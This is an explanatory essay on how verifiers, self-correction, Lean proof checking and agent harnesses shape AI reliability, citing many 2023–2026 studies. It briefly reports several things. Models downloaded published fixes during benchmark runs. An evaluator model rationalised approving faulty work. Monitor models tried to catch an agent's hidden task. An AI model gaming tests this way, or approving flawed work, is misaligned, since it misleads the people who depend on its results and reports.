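A fairly poor verifier has turned a model that is usually wrong into a system that is usually right. But more attempts can't take it past 77%, because every new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to slip through. If p is the chance that an attempt is right, r the rate of false rejections and f the rate of false acceptances, then

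highest possible success rate = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f)

Removing every false rejection would raise this limit only to 81%, while cutting false acceptances from 10% to 1% would raise it to 97%. False rejections mostly add delay, but false acceptances let wrong answers reach the user.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) applied this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* to programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. On two programming benchmarks with limited tests, a model's accuracy on one attempt was closely related to how often its wrong programs passed. They conclude that a weak model can't match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one, however many times it retries. The best number of attempts was often below ten, because after that the harm from wrong programs outweighed the benefit of extra right ones.

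Retrying can do harm partly because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose the 30% is an average over two equally common kinds of problem, easy ones that the model gets right 59% of the time and hard ones that it gets right 1% of the time. Early attempts settle most of the easy problems, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where nearly every answer the verifier accepts is wrong. From the fourth attempt on, the system adds more wrong answers than right ones, and if it never gives up, only half of its answers are right.

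Tests for real software have gaps too. Many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real programs, would not be merged into the project, according to the title of a note linked in METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

A model that checks its own work can accept an error because of the same misunderstanding that caused it. If an agent has read "Friday" as "Thursday", it will probably approve its Thursday booking every time it checks. For that request, the rate of false acceptances is close to 100%, so the check adds almost nothing.

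### Early experiments with self-criticism

In 2023 several research groups reported that models gave better answers after criticising their first ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of this work in three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It reviews its answer and describes any problems.
3. It answers the question again with the review in its context.

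They ran up to two rounds. For comparison, they ran a version in which the software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
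| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, reviewing lowered every one of these scores. Two of the earlier studies had used a key, which explains their gains. Even the scores in the last column overstate how well the models can correct themselves. The common-sense questions have five options each, so if GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried, two rounds would have raised its score from 75.8% to about 88%.

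Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and concluded that the models couldn't judge their own reasoning. A poor review can also do more harm to a strong model, which has more right answers to overturn and fewer mistakes to fix. GPT-4 got about 191 of 200 mathematics questions right the first time. A review that overturned 5% of those right answers would lose nine or ten, about as many as it could gain by fixing every mistake.

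Other forms of criticism did no better. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds, they produced nine responses and scored 83.0% on the mathematics test. A majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%. In a writing task, the reported benefit of self-criticism arose because the full requirements appeared only at the review stage. When Huang and colleagues put them in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without a review and 75.1 after one.

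Kambhampati's group came to a similar conclusion in the same year, after asking GPT-4 to colour networks and then judge its own colourings. It was no better at judging them than at producing them. Repeated attempts helped mostly because they gave a sound checker more answers to choose from. This is partly why LLM-Modulo relies on outside critics.

### Whether reasoning models catch their own mistakes

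The models in those experiments had no training in long written reasoning. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards a model for detecting a mistake before it gives its final answer, so the 2023 results may be weak evidence about current models.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the written reasoning of open models and let them continue. The models often recovered, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by continuing with the right value without comment. Models without special training in long reasoning did this too, which suggests that such training strengthens an existing ability.

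But a planted error may be easier to catch than a natural one. If someone changes 7 × 5 = 35 to 7 × 5 = 36 in a model's working, the 36 will look out of place because the model would rarely have written it. In the 2023 experiments, the models had made the mistakes themselves and might well make them again.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes such a "blind spot", in which models that correct an error in a user's message often fail to correct the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error made these failures much less common, so the models evidently could correct the errors but didn't do so unprompted. Reasoning models write such words on their own, which may explain much of their advantage.

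The results for newer models are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro must have successfully checked much of its work in its scratchpad to solve so many planning problems without tools, but it still failed on nearly a third of them. In the Princeton tests, newer agents were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures on open-ended questions. Models seem to have improved more at catching slips in the middle of a calculation than at judging whether finished work is good.

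A company can also have another model do the checking. In METR's monitoring tests, one model reviewed an agent's actions for signs of a second, hidden task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a cheaper, weaker model may not be enough to check a strong agent.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has a verifier with almost no false acceptances. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and it checks a proof as follows:

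1. A person or a model states the theorem in Lean, using definitions that Lean already has or new ones.
2. A person or a model writes the proof, usually as a series of short commands.
3. Lean expands the commands into a full derivation with nothing left out.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or theorems it has already checked.

If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean flags the gap and can also list every axiom the proof relies on. A false theorem could get through only if Lean's kernel or the computer had a fault, or if someone added a bad axiom and nobody noticed.

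With such a verifier, even a very unreliable generator can be useful. If one attempt in a thousand is right and the attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts have a better than 99.99% chance of including a correct proof. The failed attempts use computing time, but they don't mislead anyone because the verifier rejects them.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but an author who overlooks them can state a theorem that is true in Lean but differs from the one they had in mind. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, although they can skip the proof. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that a statement is false, and a valid proof may not help mathematicians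 understand why the theorem holds.

The best-known example so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, a question that was one of the Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, using a model that isn't available to the public. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof and a version in Lean.

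*Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that the agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification. If all of them ran throughout the 88 hours, they did about a hundred years of continuous work. If they used Lean mainly at the end, they must have relied on their own judgement to decide which of many partial results to trust and build on. Lean then made the result certain, but it couldn't have rescued a search that had gone wrong early. OpenAI's earlier proof about unit distances, which didn't need Lean, also suggests that models can now check informal mathematics quite well.

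People still had to choose which theorem to prove. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI's result allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of a breakdown without any force, and the mathematician Terence Tao described it on his blog. A proof checker can confirm both theorems, but it can't determine which is more informative about fluids.

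Because the kernel checks every step, people can trust a proof without being able to read it. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved in November, ran to 17.4 million lines. At five seconds a line, reading it would take someone about twelve working years. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Claude could rewrite the proof freely because Lean would reject any version with a mistake, whereas an agent shortening an airline's refund policy has no such protection.

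### Judgement without an answer key

In its November study, METR included tasks that cannot be scored automatically. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's research. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

On the design task, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can pass that bar and still not be worth running. METR's researchers probably reject many of their colleagues' ideas too, so the result shows that the models weren't yet useful for this work, but not how far behind people they were.

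The philosophical task shows how hard it is even to define a good score. METR has used a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, or LMCA, for this kind of reasoning. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how it works. LMCA contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human rater has scored each critique from 0 to 1 on its overall quality and on six other features, such as clarity and correctness. The model rates the same critiques, and its penalty depends on how far its ratings are from the person's:

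penalty = 0.5 × gap in overall quality + 0.5 × weighted gaps in the other features

If the person rates a critique 0.8 for overall quality, the model rates it 0.5, and they agree on everything else, the penalty is 0.15. If the person found the critique unclear, only overall quality and clarity count toward the penalty.

LMCA scores measure agreement with one careful reader. Lean would accept a valid proof even if every mathematician had expected it to fail, but a model loses points on LMCA for spotting a flaw that the human rater missed. The scores are still informative while models are clearly worse than people, but they'll become harder to interpret if models become as good as people, because a disagreement could then be the rater's mistake.

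Other tests suggest that models have difficulty judging arguments. *ArgBench* (2026) brings together 46 tasks in five areas, including finding arguments in a text, reasoning about them and writing them. Assessing the quality of an argument was the hardest area across five families of models. Larger models did better in general, but mainly in other areas. This is a problem for self-checking, because a model that writes a persuasive argument may not be able to tell whether it is a good one.

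METR found a similar contrast when it assessed Anthropic's Mythos models. In June, METR (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had solved software tasks that no public model it had previously tested could solve. On an open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A model cannot correct a poor choice of measure by checking its work against that measure. Mythos 5 also sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

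METR had only a few judgement tasks, and its human completion times for the new suite are mostly estimates. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that judgement tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". We know far less about how quickly models are improving at them than at programming.

### Whether the skill carries over

Most office work can be only partly checked, so progress on it depends heavily on whether training on mathematics and code also makes models better at other tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress on four measures before and after reasoning models arrived. Progress sped up on three of them: Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three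 measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this benchmark, models have five attempts to write machine-learning programs without outside tools. A computer scores these programs too, so the lack of acceleration can't be because the work is hard to check. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such a restricted setting. If that is right, skill may fail to carry over even from one kind of checkable programming to another. However, the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

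Benjamin Todd, who writes about the effects of AI, argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He finds rapid progress in nearly every area he examines, including on LMCA, and estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. But he thinks that being checkable is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on such tasks but take longer. For instance, an airline can't tell at once whether an agent handled a complaint well, but after a month it can see whether the customer complained again.

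Sceptics can reply that a slow or fallible check also makes training less reliable. In the example with the 30% generator, 7 of every 31 accepted attempts were wrong. A developer who trains a model on whatever the verifier accepts will reward those seven too. The model may then learn to produce more wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which would raise the rate of false acceptances. A false acceptance during use harms one customer, but during training it can affect the model's answers to all of them. For some work, such as choosing a research direction, the result may take years to arrive and depend on much besides the choice.

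The direct evidence on transfer is mixed. *ArgBench* trained models on some argument tasks and tested them on others. The skill generally didn't carry over well, though the results were promising for some tasks in reasoning and in judging quality. The models that Silver and colleagues tested could correct themselves without long reasoning training, so the habit may come partly from ordinary text, which covers every subject. But those experiments used mathematical reasoning, where a mistake usually contradicts something else on the page.

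Todd and Naam may disagree less about the size of the gap than it seems. If the length of task a model can finish doubles every 3.6 months, METR's rate, then a lag of two years is a hundredfold difference in task length, and Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 times between benchmarks and real work are a lag of about a year and a half. The two differ over whether the lag is growing. According to Faisal, Naam finds that the gap has roughly tripled since June, which would mean that models have improved quickly on benchmarks but hardly at all on real work. But the 80% horizons behind his figures are uncertain, so the lag could also be fairly steady.

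An employer doesn't have to wait for the answer, because many jobs that look uncheckable have parts that can be checked. A program can confirm that a rebooked ticket has the right name, date and fare, and the agent can ask the customer whether she meant Friday morning. The remaining decisions, such as whether to waive a fee for someone whose father has just died, still need a person or a model with good judgement.

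## Whether the model or the program around it does the work

When a coding agent repairs an airline's booking software, a language model proposes the change, and ordinary programs search the files, apply the edit and run the tests. Both sides of the argument about hybrids can cite a successful repair as evidence. Defenders of language models see a model using tools, much as a programmer does, while Gary Marcus sees the combination of neural networks and symbolic programs that he has long called for.

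### One agent, two labels

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, became the main example when its source code leaked in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak exposed the harness but not the model's weights, and that at least some of the product's abilities come from the harness. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus took the leak as vindication. He described print.ts, a file with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, as classical symbolic AI at the centre of the product. He wrote that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

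*Claude Code Exposed* (2026), an engineer's guide to the leaked code, places the heart of the agent in a different file, query.ts, which contains a loop. Most coding agents run a loop of this kind:

1. The harness sends the model the request, the conversation so far and a list of tools.
2. The model writes either a final answer or a call to a tool, such as a command that runs the tests.
3. The harness checks whether it may run the tool, runs it and adds the output to the conversation.
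4. The loop repeats until the model stops calling tools.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, classifies the agents by what chooses the next step. In nine of them, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, the LLM does. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) found the same arrangement in Codex CLI, the open-source OpenCode and a much smaller research prototype. But in Rossi's and Kambhampati's hybrids, a separate program decides when to call a slow solver or whether to accept a plan.

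So Marcus is right that Claude Code isn't a pure LLM, but the symbolic code in its loop mostly carries out decisions the model has made. Calling it a hybrid doesn't show which part makes it reliable. If its reliability comes mostly from the harness, the program around the model, then a better harness should help most models, and removing its tools or planning should hurt even strong ones. If it comes mostly from the model, changing the model should matter far more than changing the harness, and strong models should lose little when developers strip the harness down.

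### The same model in different harnesses

Several comparisons seem to show the importance of the harness. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a hard programming benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests how well coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 on a PDF translation task in Codex and 42.8 in OpenCode. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five harnesses running GPT-4o on 300 software problems. The best harness solved 147 problems and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five.

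But *AgentSWE* ran each pairing only once, and five runs of a single harness would also solve somewhat different problems. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how much of the difference is due to chance by running the same model in the same harness again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also blocked internet access, because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of early attempts.

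The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks five of the models solved. A range covers repeated runs.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10–11 | 13–15 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19–22 | 18–20 | 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 23–24 | 24–26 | 21–24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23–24 | 20–21 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36–37 | 37 | 38 |

In Claude Code, the strongest model solved more than three times as many tasks as the weakest. Changing the harness around Opus 5.5 changed the number of solved tasks by two at most. Across all the pairs of runs, changing the model typically changed the outcome of 26% of tasks, while changing the harness changed 13%, the same share as rerunning an identical setup.

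With only 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would go unnoticed about half the time, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on about 445 easier tasks. On those, eight of the twelve differences between pairs of harnesses were within five points, at 90% confidence. In the largest exception, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it cut off long responses and didn't ask the model to continue. This ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, so a company can't pick a harness from results with a different model.

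The harness can matter more for weaker models and other kinds of work. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open models of 26 to 120 billion parameters in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. About a quarter of the variation in scores came from the harness and how well it suited the model, and the rest came from the model itself and chance. On questions about long patient histories, Gemma 4 was right 49% of the time in one harness and 77% in another. Harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave an answer at all than in how good its answers were.

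*Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models varied less between harnesses in how often they scored at least 0.8 out of 1 (correlation −0.73). How often they got full marks did not follow this pattern (+0.16), which suggests the harness can still affect whether a strong model gets every detail right.

A harness may also affect consistency more than peak ability. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three leading models on long research tasks, with three attempts at each. For each model, the best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. But the average score for Kimi-K2.7-Code rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its developer's own harness. These differences are small, but the average matters to a user who gets only one attempt.

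Costs vary much more between harnesses than success rates do. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a lighter harness can use more tokens in total. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, which has more tools.

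### Removing one part at a time

A comparison of whole harnesses can't show which parts help. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built one harness with parts they could switch off. The planning part keeps a written task list in the model's context. The tools read, search and edit files, and without them the model has to do everything through the command line. Context management shortens or summarises old text before the context window overflows. The table gives success rates on 500 software repairs and the average cost per task for three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and one model from Mistral, all with a 128,000-token context window.

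| Harness | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral 128B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25.2% ($0.09) | 44.0% ($0.34) | 65.8% ($2.33) | 68.6% ($3.14) |
| Without planning | 13.6% ($0.02) | 46.6% ($0.25) | 67.8% ($3.31) | 69.0% ($4.65) |
| Command line only | 10.2% ($0.03) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 45.4% ($1.72) |
| Without context management | 24.8% ($0.09) | 40.2% ($0.25) | 59.8% ($2.08) | 67.4% ($3.27) |

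The smallest model needed the task list, and without it often stopped before editing anything. The two strongest models succeeded about as often with or without the list, but having it cut their costs by about 30%, mainly because they ran fewer redundant checks at the end. The largest Nemotron did slightly better with only a command line, at half the cost. Mistral's model did much worse with only a command line, and in a third of those runs it never edited a file. On a separate set of command-line tasks, though, the same change raised its score from 37% to 44%. A model's familiarity with an interface evidently matters as well as its strength.

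With a window of only 32,000 tokens, context management raised success by an average of 36 points, because without it 79% of runs overflowed. Better judgement doesn't help a model if the software ends the run before the model has finished.

Liu and Han tried similar removals with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. In the normal version of Claude Code, it solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks. It solved 36 and 37 without the editing tools, 34 without the command line, and 34 in a year-old version of Claude Code. A year of work on the harness made little difference to the score, but the choice of model made a large difference. This is hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim that scaling isn't what makes Claude Code better.

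More elaborate programs around the model have done no better. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, used tasks from past machine-learning competitions and held the model, hardware and time constant. They started with a model that could only write a program and receive error messages, then added one feature at a time. Letting it explore the files and run code itself produced by far the largest gain. Adding a search over possible solutions made no significant difference with any of the four search methods they tried. An agent with a few simple tools, working in a single session of up to 24 hours, won medals in 55.7% of one set of competitions. Encouraging the agent to delegate work lowered this to 45.2%, and three agents that could message each other won medals in 33.3%.

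The same simple agent was then compared with four published systems. With the open model GLM 5.2, it won medals in 62.5% of competitions, against 47.1% for the best of the others. One of the elaborate systems came out ahead only with the smaller Gemma 4, and that lead could be due to chance. The simple agent's model calls cost more, about $12 a run compared with $2 for one of the other systems, because it resends the whole history of a long session at each step.

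The largest gain supports Marcus's argument, since an agent that runs code relies on symbolic software for an important part of the work. Interpreters, search tools and test suites clearly help. But his argument also covers developers' rules about what the model should do next, and there is much less evidence that strong models benefit from those.

### The bitter lesson and its limits

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton argued that general methods that improve with more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Many developers now apply this argument to harnesses, the programs around models, although Sutton doubts that LLMs are the right foundation. A harness rule that compensates for a model's weakness is useful until a new model no longer has that weakness. By then, part of the skill is in the model's weights. *Risks and controls for multi-agent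 systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that today's agents owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning in planning and tool use.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes one such case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be running out of context, so the company's engineers had the harness clear the context and pass the job to a fresh agent with notes. Opus 4.5 mostly lacked this habit, and the engineers removed the resets, which had become "dead weight". The harness had also made the model build applications in short stages, one feature at a time. The engineers dropped the stages with Opus 4.6, which worked coherently for more than two hours without them.

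A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) similarly says that mechanisms built for a weaker model "turned into shackles" when the model improved. Another expects shallow scaffolding to disappear but context management and fast verification to last.

Anthropic's engineers did keep two parts of their harness. A planner turns a one-line request into a full specification, and the model built less ambitious applications without it. An evaluator, another copy of Claude, clicks through the finished application and reports faults. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing. In an earlier test with Opus 4.5, the full harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the harness produced a playable video game. These were individual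 runs, and an engineer judged them by trying out the results. They suggest that an evaluator is worth paying for when a task is slightly too hard for the model alone, and which tasks those are changes with each new model.

Some features of a harness become more useful as models improve. Anthropic reports that on a web research test, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had to summarise its earlier work. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter its own search results raised its score from 45.3% to 61.6%. The filtering program is symbolic, but the model wrote it for the task.

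*Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) suggests that the bitter lesson has another limit because it applies most strongly where data is plentiful. Models have been trained on many web applications, but people may still need to design the process for building a novel system.

Limits on what an agent may do are useful even when the model is skilled. Anthropic recommends that a harness ask the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. A better model would be less likely to delete a production database by mistake, but the owner may still want a program that stops it from doing so without permission.

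### Fast and slow modes in one network

If a single network can answer both intuitively and deliberately, System 2 doesn't have to be a separate component. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same model towards each style. With GPT-4o's help, they wrote 2,000 questions based on ten mental shortcuts that Kahneman describes, and gave each question an intuitive and an analytical answer. They made the two kinds of answer about equally long so that the models wouldn't just learn to write more or less. They then trained each copy to make one kind of answer more probable relative to the other. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on five tests.

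| Test | Original model | Trained towards System 1 | Trained towards System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction problems | 82.5% | 80.8% | 89.9% |
| Single-equation problems | 90.7% | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.5% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Questions with unstated steps (StrategyQA) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 60.9% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 71.1% | 72.2% | 67.9% |

The analytical version was better at mathematics and the intuitive version at common sense. But the intuitive version barely improved on the original model at common sense, and most of the gap arose because analytical training made the model worse. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of answer in seven proportions, accuracy changed gradually, with no sign of a switch from one system to another.

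They also built a chooser that runs both versions and keeps one answer. It looks at how evenly each model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens (its uncertainty), and how much that varies during the answer:

score = w × average uncertainty + (1 − w) × variation in uncertainty

Each quantity is a model's share of the two models' total, w is less than one half, and the chooser picks the answer from the model with the lower score. If w is 0.4 and the intuitive model has 40% of the uncertainty and 30% of the variation, it scores 0.34 and the analytical model scores 0.66, so the chooser keeps the intuitive answer. This method did better than either model alone on nearly all the tests. The study used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the chooser is a small program outside both of them, much like Rossi's controller.

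Liu and Han turned off the scratchpad in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without changing its weights. Its success rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but didn't fall in Claude Code or OpenCode, where it took more steps instead. With so few tasks, chance could explain part of this. The agent may also have made up for the missing reasoning by trying things out and reading the results, in which case its deliberation would have been spread over the whole loop of actions and results.

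These results weaken the argument that a language model needs a separate System 2 to deliberate. But a separate component can still be useful because it makes different mistakes. Anthropic's evaluator is separate only in that it runs in its own session. At first it found real faults but then produced reasons to approve the work anyway, and it became strict enough only after several rounds of adjustment. A second copy of the same model may also misread the airline's refund rule in the same way as the first. A test that an employee wrote from the rule would probably expose that mistake.
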